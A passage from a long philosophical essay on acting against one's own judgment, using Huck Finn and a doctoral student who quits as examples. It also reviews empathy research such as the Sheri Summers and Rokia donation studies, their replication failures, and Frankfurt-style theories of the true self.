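Many philosophers think that this misses what is wrong with akrasia. They hold that it is irrational to believe you ought to do something without intending to do it, because the two attitudes don't fit together, whether or not the belief is true and however well things turn out. Brunero gives the example of someone who believes that he ought to take the day off but intends to go to the office. If he really ought to go to the office, he has a good reason for his intention, but the intention still conflicts with his belief. The same is true if he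 has an internal reason he doesn't know about, such as that he would get a lot done there.

This requirement is less severe than it sounds. It has two readings:

- **Narrow scope:** If you believe you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if you believe you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow reading, Sam's foolish belief requires him to intend to become a hermit. John Broome, who prefers the wide reading, objects that just holding a belief can't create an obligation to act on it. The wide reading rules out only having the belief while lacking the intention, so Sam and Huck can each satisfy it by giving up their belief. Someone who denies that akrasia can be rational can therefore agree with Arpaly that Huck shouldn't turn Jim in and that Emily shouldn't stay, but still insist that both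 are irrational as long as they believe they should.

Brunero uses this to answer Audi. He grants that John is more rational to let his daughter go out than to punish her, but one bad option can be better than another. John could also have stopped believing that he ought to punish her, which would have fitted the rest of his character just as well without the conflict. Brunero compares John to a driver stuck on a railway line who reverses to escape the train and runs over your dog. Saving his own life doesn't excuse the driver if he could have driven forward safely.

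Arpaly can accept all of this, as Brunero himself points out, because she says only that akrasia is sometimes *more* rational than the alternative. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, objects even to the comparison. He says Arpaly treats the judgment as fixed and then asks whether the agent should follow it. But the agent could give up the judgment, so any argument against following it is really an argument for giving it up.

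That seems right as a point about deliberation. But Emily never gave up her judgment, and we can still ask which of her two options would have been more rational while she held it. Similarly, if a driver stopped on a railway crossing refuses to go forward, it is still more rational for him to reverse than to wait for the train.

Brunero thinks that akrasia can be rational, but not for Audi's reasons. He changes John into Jack, who knows that he has too little evidence for his belief that he ought to punish his daughter, but also knows that he can't get rid of it before he has to decide, though therapy might help eventually. Brunero thinks that Jack can therefore rationally act against the belief, even though Jack isn't fully rational, since he still holds a belief that he thinks is unsupported. This exception doesn't help Emily or Huck, because neither of them thinks that their judgment is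 unsupported.

### Giving up the judgment

If coherence requires Emily only to resolve the conflict, she needs a way to decide which side to give up. Hinchman thinks that failing to act on a judgment can be a reasonable starting point for abandoning it. He imagines someone who has concluded that she should make a sudden career move and should phone about it right now, but who pulls back as she reaches for the phone. She may simply be afraid. But she may also feel that she isn't a good judge of this matter, at least for the moment, which may lead her to reconsider.

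T. M. Scanlon had argued that this gets things backwards. If you judge that you have compelling reason to do something, you should give up that judgment only if you see a reason to revise it, and your failure to decide to do it is hardly ever such a reason. This is clearly right in some cases. Someone who concludes that he needn't exercise because he can't face it, for example, is making an excuse.

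Hinchman replies that mistrust of one's judgment can make a person reopen the question without yet giving her a new answer. It doesn't have to be a premise in an argument. The person who can't face exercising may also reopen the question and find the case for exercise as good as before. Hinchman accepts that in some cases a person should try harder to get over the feeling. He says rationality requires only that she not rest content with the conflict, not that she resolve it in a particular way.

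Hinchman also accepts that this procedure can lead people away from the truth. He imagines a "Bizarro Huck" who judges that he ought to help Jim escape, can't bring himself to show such disregard for the law, and gives up his judgment as rash. This boy may be reasoning well by his own standards, and Hinchman is willing to call his mistrust of his judgment praiseworthy. So the coherence view can explain what is wrong with Emily's state of mind, but it gives no way to determine whether her dissatisfaction or her plan is the better guide.

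### Whether the fault is in the belief

Joshi tries to keep the coherence requirement while explaining why Huck's action seems so much better than his judgment. In his view, everyone who acts akratically is irrational, but the irrationality isn't always in how they act. Huck's irrationality is theoretical, meaning that it lies in what he believes.

On the usual picture, a rational person first forms a belief about what she ought to do, which then causes the matching intention. If the intention is missing, the fault must lie in the step from belief to intention. Joshi proposes instead that a person's evidence directly determines both what it is rational for her to believe and what it is rational for her to intend. On this view, her evidence never supports believing that she ought to do something while not intending to do it, so if she believes this without the intention, either the belief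 or the lack of intention, or both, must go against her evidence.

Emily has the right intention and the wrong belief, the reverse of the teacher who goes on watching television. Her time in the laboratory is evidence that she should leave, even though she doesn't think of it as evidence, and Joshi says explicitly that a person's evidence can differ from what she takes it to be. Emily's evidence supports both leaving and believing that she ought to leave, but she leaves without believing that she ought to.

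This is an attractive account of Emily, because the evidence she ignores is her own daily experience. It is less clear that it fits Twain's Huck, because the respectable people he knows all say that runaway slaves should be returned. If that testimony counts as good evidence, Huck's belief may be reasonable, and on Joshi's account his action would then be irrational. Joshi could answer that what Huck has seen of Jim outweighs the testimony, or that testimony is a poor source of moral belief. But then his verdict on where Huck went wrong depends on a theory of moral evidence that others may not share.

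Defenders of coherence may also feel that Joshi has explained away what they care about. He takes the clash between belief and intention as a sign that one of them is unsupported, whereas Broome thinks there is something wrong with the clash itself.

### How it looks to Emily

Emily may well think she was too weak to finish. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, argues that acting against one's judgment is different from being weak-willed. Holton and McIntyre had already separated the two by defining weakness of will as giving up a resolution made to withstand temptation. But they added that the resolution must have been reasonable, so Emily couldn't be weak-willed if finishing the degree was a bad plan.

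Yao thinks the quality of the plan doesn't settle this. She imagines that she and a friend, after watching a film about a hunger strike, each resolve to go without food for a week and a half. The friend lasts three days, while Yao gives up at ten o'clock on the first morning. It is good that both gave up, but only Yao was weak. She thinks weakness depends on how well a person holds out against things like pain, boredom and fatigue, compared with a normal adult.

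By this standard, if Emily put up with years of misery before she left, she wasn't weak. She might even have been strong-willed in leaving. Yao regards strength of will as a virtue of execution, like diligence or efficiency, which a person can show while acting against her own judgment. Emily could tell her supervisor, turn down an offer of extra funding and clear her desk while still thinking that she ought to stay. So Emily can't judge whether leaving is a mistake by whether it feels like giving in.

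Other people may be better placed than Emily to tell whether her reluctance is well founded. If her flatmate notices that she puts off going to the laboratory but happily stays up late helping undergraduates with their statistics, the flatmate may reasonably conclude that Emily's reluctance is based on better information than her plan to finish. Emily has only the reluctance and a list of arguments for finishing. Another student may feel the same reluctance because of a failed experiment and a dark winter, and be glad by the summer that she stayed. Readers of Arpaly's paper know which kind of case Emily's is because Arpaly tells them.

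If the flatmate tells Emily what she has seen, Emily may change her mind, and she will then be following her judgment when she leaves. She can be right to act against her judgment, but once she knows she is right, she can't still hold that judgment in good faith.

Emily could learn in advance that her feelings are worth consulting if she had a record of how often they had been right. Philosophers who study knowledge often discuss people who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. Such a person has no reason to trust her first guess, but after a few hundred correct ones she does. Emily is unlikely to build such a record, because hardly anyone starts more than one doctorate.

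## The sick child moved up the waiting list

When one person can't build up a record of her feelings, psychologists can give many people the same choice and prompt the feeling in only some of them. In the best-known experiment of this kind, sympathy made people less fair when they faced a choice about a dying girl.

### Sheri Summers

Batson et al. (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness. A charity could relieve her suffering, but she was low on its waiting list. The children ahead of her had waited longer and were in more desperate need (psychologist Paul Bloom, in the Carnegie Council talk *Against Empathy*, 2016). Participants could move Sheri up the list, but those children would then have to wait longer.

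Before the interview, the researchers told some participants to stay objective and the others to imagine the situation from Sheri's point of view, according to *Against Empathy*, Prospect's review of Bloom's book of that name. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016), Bloom writes that three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings wanted to move her up the list, compared with one-third of those who tried to be objective.

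This is good evidence that empathy can make people unfair, but the size of the effect is less clear. Everyone was given one set of instructions or the other, so some of the gap may come from people who would normally have helped Sheri but held back because the researchers wanted objectivity. A third of the objective group still favoured her, perhaps because it is hard to listen to a dying child without feeling anything.

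In the paper's other experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. Those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to favour that person, yet they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral. If they also thought that, all things considered, they ought to be fair, they were akratic in much the same way as Huck, except that they should have followed their judgment rather than their sympathy. They may instead have decided that kindness mattered more than fairness this time.

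Batson and his colleagues concluded only that empathy and the wish to be just are separate motives that sometimes cooperate and sometimes conflict. In *Paradoxes of person‐centred care*, Summer Meranius, Holmström and colleagues (2020) apply this to hospitals, suggesting that staff who rely on empathy may favour patients who have their attention, resemble them or are easy to like. They infer this risk from laboratory experiments and don't measure how often such favouritism happens on wards.

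Sympathy also varies with things that have little to do with need. Batson reports in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that people felt more concern for a child, a dog or a puppy than for a student. Some of that may be reasonable, since a student can usually do more to help himself. Loewenstein and Small's *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* describes a bias that is harder to defend. Researchers asked people at a health club to imagine hikers lost overnight without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than those about to start to think that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, even though their own thirst was no evidence of how the hikers felt.

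### Rokia and the three million

People may also care more about Sheri because she has a name and a voice, whereas they know the children ahead of her only as places on a list. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested how thinking harder affects this tendency.

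Researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. People gave an average of $2.83 when the letter was about Rokia and $1.17 when it had statistics.

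Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. It mentioned that the public sent $700,000 after a child known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas. These participants gave the statistical victims $1.26, hardly more than those who hadn't read the lesson, but they gave Rokia only $1.36. The lesson made donations more consistent mainly by reducing what people gave to Rokia.

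Small and colleagues ran three more studies to find out why. Readers might have concluded from the lesson that people give *too much* to individuals, so the researchers told 99 new participants either that people react more strongly to individuals or that they react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. In another study, with 159 people, participants gave an average of $2.38 when shown Rokia's picture alone, but $1.43 when the same letter also included the statistics.

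The 165 people in the last study were not told about the effect. Some did sums about how far an object travels, while others wrote down what they felt when they heard words such as "baby". Rokia got $1.19 on average from people who had done sums and $2.34 from those who had described their feelings. The statistical victims got about $1.50 in either case.

Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so the inconsistency doesn't show whether Rokia was getting too much or the others too little. This weakens the objection, which someone who distrusts sympathy might raise, that the sums had removed a bias. They also suggest that sympathy for particular victims may be a "second best" arrangement. Spreading the money more evenly would save more lives, but without such sympathy people might give much less in total.

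Thinking does not always make people less generous, because what they conclude depends on what they already believe. Small and colleagues cite a study in which participants decided whether people with AIDS should get subsidised treatment. When a distracting task made it hard to think, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for catching the disease. Without the distraction, liberals helped those patients as much as other patients, while conservatives still gave them less.

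The donation results now look doubtful. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman, 2024) found no sign that people give more to an identified victim. In the original experiment, identifying the victim explained about 6 percent of the variation in donations. The new estimate was zero, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent. FORRT's entry for *Sympathy and callousness* in a database of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure.

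The wider literature isn't much more encouraging. In a signed peer review, Feldman cites a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results, which found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and how much people helped. One of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and his colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average correlation fell to 0.002, and the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

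This removes much of the evidence that a photograph distorts giving. It also removes the evidence that analysis makes people callous, since there was no longer a gap in donations for analysis to close. Giving Rokia and the statistical victims the same amount is sensible, because two dollars buys about as much food for one hungry child as for another, however many others there are.

People's giving does not always follow need. Small (2010) notes that donors gave $1,839 for each person affected by Hurricane Katrina, $37 for each victim of the 2005 Kashmir earthquake, $10 for each person affected by AIDS and $3 for each malaria patient. Many things besides sympathy could explain these differences, including news coverage and Katrina having struck a rich country whose citizens did much of the giving. But the amounts are not a plausible ranking of how badly each group needed help.

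### The case against empathy

Bloom thinks the problem with empathy is general. *Against Empathy* (Bloom, 2014) defines it as experiencing the world as you think someone else does, especially feeling their pain. This is much narrower than what Bennett means by sympathy. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. The Cato Institute's *Against Empathy* repeats his example of Kathy Fiscus, a three-year-old who fell down a well in California in 1949 and held the country's attention through a 52-hour rescue attempt.

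The Washington Examiner's *Feeling Your Pain* reports that Bloom also objects to spending $100,000 to turn San Francisco into Gotham City for a day to please a five-year-old with leukaemia. The same money could have bought enough mosquito nets to save dozens of children from malaria. And a person who relied on empathy alone would miss wrongs that have no particular victim, such as cheating on taxes.

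Bloom also thinks empathy makes people overrate present harms and underrate future ones. The mother in Bennett's essay makes this mistake if she gives in and keeps her sick, screaming child from the doctor. Unlike the people who favoured Sheri, she isn't neglecting anyone else, because the child she feels for is the one who needs the doctor. She is also right that the child is terrified. But she feels the fright much more vividly than the illness, even though the fright will be over in a few minutes and the illness may not be.

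Bennett therefore refuses to give his sympathies "a blank cheque". He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that someone horrified by particular incidents should not have become a pacifist because of them. He also values principles because one adopted in a better mood can keep a person from behaving badly when he is too tired, angry or depressed to feel much for anyone. On the most generous view of sympathy that Bennett considers, good principles are a kind of store of a person's best feelings. If so, the mother's belief that sick children should see doctors may also come partly from sympathy.

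The philosopher Jesse Prinz has questioned whether morality requires empathy. Children who empathise more may also help more, but this doesn't show that a child must empathise to learn that hitting is wrong. Psychopaths, who lack empathy, do seem to have trouble with moral judgment. Prinz replies that they are also deficient in other emotions, including guilt, and that this may cause the trouble. He would rather rely on emotions such as anger at injustice, which don't require sharing the victim's feelings.

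Prinz may well be right that people can manage without empathy, but it could still be a good guide when they have it. Huck never talked to an abolitionist, so his feeling for Jim was all he had to set against his principles.

### What the critics leave standing

In a passage quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Light & Verity*, Bloom says that being a good person probably has more to do with "distanced feelings of compassion and kindness", combined with intelligence, self-control and a sense of justice. Sheri is an awkward example for him because Batson uses "empathic concern" to mean feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. Batson's work is therefore evidence about the feelings Bloom recommends as well as the ones he attacks.

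Compassion can mislead people too. Lupoli et al. (2017) had participants read a badly written essay and give feedback to its writer. Those made to feel compassion for the writer told more lies meant to help that person. A student who never hears that an essay is bad won't learn to write a better one, though a kind lie may sometimes be harmless or even right, as Huck's was.

The American Scholar's *Feeling No Pain* finds a worse problem in Bloom's argument, which is that he labels feelings by their results. After the school shooting at Newtown, people all over America sent donations that Bloom considers excessive, and he attributes them to empathy. He attributes generosity he considers reasonable to compassion. With these labels, empathy is bound to have a poor record. Defenders of sympathy can make the same mistake in reverse, by counting whatever goes well as sympathy and dismissing the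 rest as squeamishness or sentimentality.

Current Affairs' *Empathy* (2017) argues that Bloom's book really defends a milder claim, that people should base moral decisions on reason, not emotion. Huck's case gives us reason to doubt even this plausible-sounding claim, because he would have turned Jim in if he had followed his reasoning. Bloom could answer that Huck should have reasoned better, but Huck was already trying to reason well.

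Some evidence also suggests that less empathy makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for others. In *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, 87 of 508 participants approved a transplant in a moral dilemma where it was the utilitarian choice, meaning it would do the most good overall. They averaged 19.9 for empathic concern, compared with 24.5 for those who refused. The experiment can't show whether empathy misled the majority, as a utilitarian will think, or helped them see that some ways of doing good are wrong, as most other people will think.

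More recent work suggests that feeling and reasoning often support each other. Law et al. (2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the money they give away, with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 members of the general public. According to Good Good Good's summary of the study, *No more 'heart vs. head'*, empathy and reasoning each predicted wider helping, and people helped most fairly when they had both. But the study relied on self-reports, and it can't show that making someone more empathetic would make them fairer. It also measured how much people care about and are moved by suffering, which is broader than the empathy Bloom criticises. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that caring about distant strangers requires suppressing one's feelings.

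### From distress to injustice

For Batson, empathy and justice are separate motives. Kleist (2009), in *Huck Finn the Inverse Akratic*, draws on the psychologist Martin Hoffman to argue that the motive of justice can develop from empathy. The process begins with empathic distress, when one person is upset because another is. The first person may then notice that the other doesn't deserve what is happening to them. Hoffman calls this mismatch between how someone behaves and how others treat them a lack of reciprocity. The distress then turns into a feeling of injustice, which may include anger at whoever is responsible.

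Kleist takes an example from Hoffman's account of a study by Robert Coles. A white fourteen-year-old in the American South harassed a black boy at his school for weeks. Then he began to see the boy as just another kid, defended him against the others and apologized to him. When Coles asked what had changed his mind, the white teenager said that the boy had always behaved himself, whatever people did to him, and that something in himself had begun to change. Kleist thinks Huck went through something similar on the raft, where he saw that Jim was a good man and that people treated him badly anyway.

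This account of how sympathy could lead someone towards a moral reason is plausible, since the white boy's first answer is about what the other boy deserved rather than how unpleasant it was to watch him suffer. But sympathy for Sheri Summers can work the same way. She is brave and bright and has done nothing to deserve her illness, so people who feel for her may come to think it unfair that she has to wait. The children ahead of her may be just as brave, but they haven't been interviewed, and a feeling of injustice on her behalf can make people unjust to them.

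Kleist also says that nobody can have a feeling of injustice without some understanding of justice. He suggests that Huck learned early to treat people with respect and praise good character, and applied this to Jim. If so, the feeling depends partly on upbringing, which can support it but can also limit it, as it does when Huck thinks about Jim's children.

### When judgment and feeling disagree

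A simple illustrative model helps to separate these issues. Nobody has measured its numbers. Suppose a person faces many choices between two options, exactly one of which is right. For each choice, her judgment is right with probability *p*, her feeling is right with probability *q*, and both are right with probability *b*.

Her feeling is right and her judgment wrong in *q* − *b* of the cases, while her judgment is right and her feeling wrong in *p* − *b*. They conflict in all of these cases and in no others, so they conflict with probability *p* + *q* − 2*b*. When they do, the probability that her feeling is right is:

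(*q* − *b*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*b*)

If the two make their mistakes independently, *b* is *p* times *q*. The table shows two examples of this, followed by one in which they are right together more often than independence would predict.

| *p* (judgment right) | *q* (feeling right) | *b* (both right) | They conflict | Feeling right when they conflict | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 34% | 21% | 3% |
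| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 54% | 78% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 40% | 88% | 25% |

The feeling is right 70 percent of the time in every row. Someone whose judgment is right nine times out of ten should still usually follow her judgment when the two disagree, while someone whose judgment is worse than a coin toss should usually follow the feeling. In general, the feeling is more likely to be right in a disagreement if *q* is greater than *p*, whatever *b* is. So Bloom's example and Bennett's example of Huck needn't imply different views of how good sympathy is. Bloom is thinking of people who know that needier children should go first, whereas Huck's principles about slavery are nearly always wrong.

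In the last row, the feeling is right in 88 percent of conflicts instead of 78, but only because there are fewer conflicts. The judgment is wrong in 60 out of 100 cases. The independent feeling conflicts with it in 42 of those 60, while the less independent feeling conflicts with it in only 35 and agrees with it in the other 25. A person who looked only at her conflicts would think her feeling had become a better guide, even though it now conflicted with fewer of her mistaken judgments.

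Judgment and feeling probably make some of the same mistakes. Clarke argues that Huck's principles shape his sympathies, and sympathy can also shape judgment. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, 27 people rated the fairness of a 90–10 split. Their average rating was 2.16 when they felt empathy for the person responsible and 1.15 when they didn't. They were also less outraged when they felt empathy, though they still thought the split was unfair. A person whose sympathy changes her view of what is fair will feel less conflict, whether or not her new view is better.

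### Why Huck can't supply the numbers

Huck's lie to the slave hunters is one case in which feeling was right and judgment was wrong. On its own, it shows only that such cases are possible, and so that *q* is greater than *b*. If we had drawn it at random from all of Huck's decisions, it would also favour the second row of the table over the first by six to one, because such cases turn up 42 percent of the time with the numbers in the second row and 7 percent of the time with those in the first.

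But philosophers chose this case because sympathy overrides judgment in it and turns out to be right. They could have found such a case even if sympathy were nearly always wrong. The Sheri Summers study has the same limitation, since Batson and his colleagues designed her story so that helping her would be unfair. They learned how people respond to that kind of conflict, but not how common it is.

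The numbers would also depend on which cases we counted. The mother's sympathy may be an excellent guide to when her child needs comfort but a poor one to when he needs a doctor. A single average for all her sympathetic feelings would hide this difference, so it would do little to help her decide whether to trust her sympathy when the doctor arrives.

Someone would also have to decide which acts were right. This is fairly easy for a waiting list, where nearly everyone agrees that the neediest children should go first. But respectable people in Huck's Missouri would have judged his lie to the slave hunters wrong.

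## The unwilling addict, and which part of a person counts as the self

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The man wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. He wants the second desire to win, but the craving is too strong and he takes the drug. Frankfurt thought such a man could sensibly call the craving "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). The craving is plainly his in one sense, since he is the one who feels it, but Frankfurt meant that the man doesn't identify with it.

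People say something similar when they apologise for losing their temper and add that they weren't themselves. If only some of a person's motives count as part of the self, then whether Huck's sympathy is one of them may affect how much credit he deserves. It certainly affects what someone should preserve when trying to work out what Huck really wants.

### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's explanation was that people have desires about their own desires. The unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants not to act on that desire. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* compares him with an addict whom Frankfurt calls a wanton. The wanton may also be torn about taking the drug, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. The unwilling addict does have a preference, and he acts against it when he takes the drug.

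Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is equally unable to stop but is happy with his craving. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that neither addict controls what he does, so if responsibility depends on control, they are equally responsible. Frankfurt, however, held that the unwilling addict isn't morally responsible for taking the drug, but that the willing addict is, because he acts on a desire he has made his own.

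Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), objected that desires about desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should have any special authority. He instead distinguished what a person merely wants from what she values. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, illustrate this with a frustrated parent who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes feels an urge to scream at him. She has both desires but values only the first.

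Both accounts seem right about the addict and the parent. On both, what a person endorses on reflection represents her, and she has to put up with the rest. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition relies on the related idea of the person one wishes one were.

### Huck as an unwilling rescuer

When the slave hunters question Huck, he is in much the same position as the addict. He has resolved to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and puts this down to weakness. On Frankfurt's account, his reluctance looks like a force other than his own. Huck would then deserve no more credit for saving Jim than the addict deserves blame for taking the drug. But Huck's admirers give him credit for the motive he disowns, and Arpaly and Schroeder use this as an objection to all views that identify a person with her reflective side.

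Frankfurt's test is which desire a person wants to act on, and someone can want to act on a desire he thinks is wicked. When Huck tears up the letter and says he'll go to hell, he seems to take Jim's side against his own conscience, so Frankfurt can count the decision as Huck's own. Watson, who looks at what Huck thinks is worth doing, would find this harder. But when Huck faces the slave hunters, he just gives up trying to tell on Jim. Frankfurt could credit him with that only if giving up counts as taking a side.

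It is also doubtful that the addict's disapproval explains why his craving seems alien. Imagine a girl whose church teaches that music is sinful. She keeps slipping away to a neighbour's piano, is ashamed of it and prays to lose the longing. She rejects her desire as the addict rejects his, but few people outside her church would call it alien to her. They would probably say that she is a musician at heart. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, people tend to count a rejected desire as part of someone's true self when it is a desire to do something good. So we may find the addict's craving alien partly because we think the drug is bad for him.

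### Depth and fit

Arpaly and Schroeder reject the idea that one part of the mind, such as reason, is the real person. On their Whole Self theory, how much praise or blame someone deserves for an act depends on how well the motives behind it are integrated into her personality. Motives are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict with her other deep beliefs and desires. This depth is similar to the depth of concern that separates Huck from Goebbels.

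The theory explains why the unwilling addict seems less responsible than the willing one. The unwilling addict's craving is strong, but it conflicts with nearly everything else he cares about, such as keeping his job and looking after his children, so taking the drug expresses little of him. His disapproval of the craving still matters, but only as one more attitude that conflicts with it.

Huck's reluctance fits him much better. It is consistent with his promise to keep Jim's secret, his apology to Jim and his pleasure in Jim's company. It conflicts with his belief in property, but that belief doesn't influence him much, since he and Jim live partly on stolen chickens and watermelons. On this theory, he therefore deserves credit for the lie even though he is ashamed of it.

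Fit can count in favour of bad motives too. After twenty years, an addict may have lost his job and his children, and his only remaining friends may be people he takes drugs with. His craving now fits the rest of his life quite well. The Whole Self theory seems to imply that taking the drug has become more fully his own act, even if he hates it as much as ever. This conclusion is harsh, because the craving fits only after the addiction has destroyed most of what conflicted with it.

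Huck's racism is also better integrated with the rest of his character than his belief in property. It affects whom he feels sorry for, as when he sides with the owner of Jim's children, and it leads him to treat Jim as an exception when he admires him. If the self is the whole person, this racism is part of Huck's self. He can still deserve credit for protecting Jim, but this view of the self doesn't support the idea that he is an egalitarian underneath.

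### The Huck who turns Jim in

Some philosophers locate the real self in what a person cares about, whether or not she endorses it. In Sripada's version, to care about something is to want it for its own sake and to be committed to continuing to want it. People who care about something also tend to judge it favourably, and to be happy when it does well and upset when it does badly. Sripada holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if one of her cares is among the motives that decisively produce it. Huck meets this condition because he cares about Jim, whatever he thinks of himself for doing so.

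Fernando Rudy-Hiller argues in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* that such views fail when we reverse Huck's choice. He defines inverse enkrasia as doing wrong by following a mistaken considered judgment that, without the person realizing it, goes against her true values and cares. His main example is a boy just like Huck who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. This boy cares about Jim but acts on a rule he has merely absorbed from his town. If people were responsible only for what expresses their cares, he wouldn't be to blame for betraying his friend, which is hard to believe.

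Another of Rudy-Hiller's examples is a young admirer of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. The admirer preaches selfishness but is habitually generous. One day she notices the mismatch, musters her willpower and scornfully refuses to volunteer for a local charity. The refusal is out of character, but she still seems blameworthy. Rudy-Hiller concludes that praise and blame depend on the regard for other people that someone shows in acting, even if it is quite unrepresentative of them.

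One objection is that the boy who turns Jim in must care about slavery at least a little, or the rule wouldn't move him. Rudy-Hiller replies that a person can be in the grip of a norm without caring about it. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her. A critic could also say that the boy's betrayal expresses his care for property rights. Rudy-Hiller answers that, by the same reasoning, almost any act would express a care. If we said that the unwilling addict cares about pleasure, his drug-taking would express his real self too.

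The kosher example helps, but the less the rule about runaway slaves has to do with what the boy cares about, the more he resembles a victim of brainwashing, whom Sripada would excuse. It also becomes less clear that he shows Jim any ill will. Rudy-Hiller can reply that the boy treats Miss Watson's ownership as a good enough reason to ruin his friend's life, and that this is bad enough however he came to think so.

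The argument is a weaker objection to the Whole Self theory than to Sripada's, because the Whole Self theory allows for degrees of blame. On that theory, the boy can be to blame but less so than a committed slave catcher, and Rudy-Hiller grants that his characters may be less blameworthy than wholehearted racists and egoists. His conclusion would also help Huck's admirers, because they could praise Huck for acting out of regard for Jim without having to show that this regard is part of his real self.

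### Where people look for the true self

Rudy-Hiller notes that he has no data on how people judge inverse enkrasia. But psychologists have studied what leads people to call one side of a divided person the true self.

Newman and colleagues gave 54 students one of two stories about a man whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In the story based loosely on Huck, he shares the racist views of the people around him but sometimes feels drawn towards racial equality and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop. In the other, he believes in equality but feels drawn towards discrimination. The students rated statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). They agreed more that the man's true self drew him towards equality (average 4.07) than that it drew him towards discrimination (5.63). Their ratings of what he felt and believed hardly differed between the stories, so they seem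 to have accepted similar facts about his mind but reached different conclusions about who he was.

The same paper has an experiment on weakness of will, in which some of the 139 participants read about a professional assassin. In one version he decides to quit but goes on killing for the money. In the other he is sure that he should continue, but a feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he looks for honest work. Other participants read similar stories about a robber. The average rating for weakness of will was 5.73 for the men who carried on with crime and 2.74 for the men who gave it up, though all of them had gone against their own decisions. People who use the phrase this way would probably not call Huck weak, even if he does.

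The clearest evidence that these judgments depend on the observer comes from Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014). They described a man called Mark, an evangelical Christian who thinks homosexuality is wrong and coaches gay people in resisting their attractions, but who is openly attracted to men himself. In another version, Mark is a secular humanist who thinks homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and teaches people to overcome their negative feelings about it, but he has such feelings himself. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, report how many people thought that only his feelings expressed his true self, and how many thought that his feelings and beliefs both did:

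| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Mark: only his feelings | 57% | 26% |
| Christian Mark: both | 30% | 42% |
| Humanist Mark: only his feelings | 38% | 68% |
| Humanist Mark: both | 43% | 20% |

Liberals were more likely to dismiss Mark's belief as superficial when he opposed homosexuality, and conservatives were more likely to do so when he accepted it. But participants' values don't explain everything in the table. In each group, between 68 and 88 percent chose one of the two answers that counted Mark's feelings as part of his true self, even when the group presumably disapproved of those feelings. People would not have answered this way if they ordinarily thought that only reflective endorsements represented a person's true self.

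Christian Mark resembles a real man, Mark Pierpont, whom Joshua Knobe had used as an example. In a discussion collected in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), the commentator Noah Millman bets that Pierpont would say the real him is the one in conflict. Millman adds that the desires and the repression both come from Pierpont, rather than from the devil and society. A sizeable minority in each group gave Millman's answer about the fictional Mark.

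Feldman, whose team failed to replicate the finding about Rokia, had more success with the true-self findings. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the original studies, though not the one about Mark, with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, for instance by giving up drinking or taking it up. On a nine-point scale, they rated those who had changed for the better at 6.81 for being true to themselves, and those who had changed for the worse at 5.23. Among the exceptions, 233 people thought a change for the worse showed a boss's true self, while only 180 thought this of a change for the better.

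The effect of politics was much larger than in the original study. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as becoming less sexist, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as becoming religious. Conservatives gave 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones.

### A racist who helps

In *Huck vs. JoJo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) tested praise and blame directly. JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf, is a dictator's son who grows up admiring his father and, like him, tortures people on a whim. Wolf thought most people would say that JoJo wasn't responsible, because of his upbringing. In an earlier study by Faraci and Shoemaker, participants rated his blameworthiness at about 5 out of 7, only somewhat below that of a torturer with a normal childhood.

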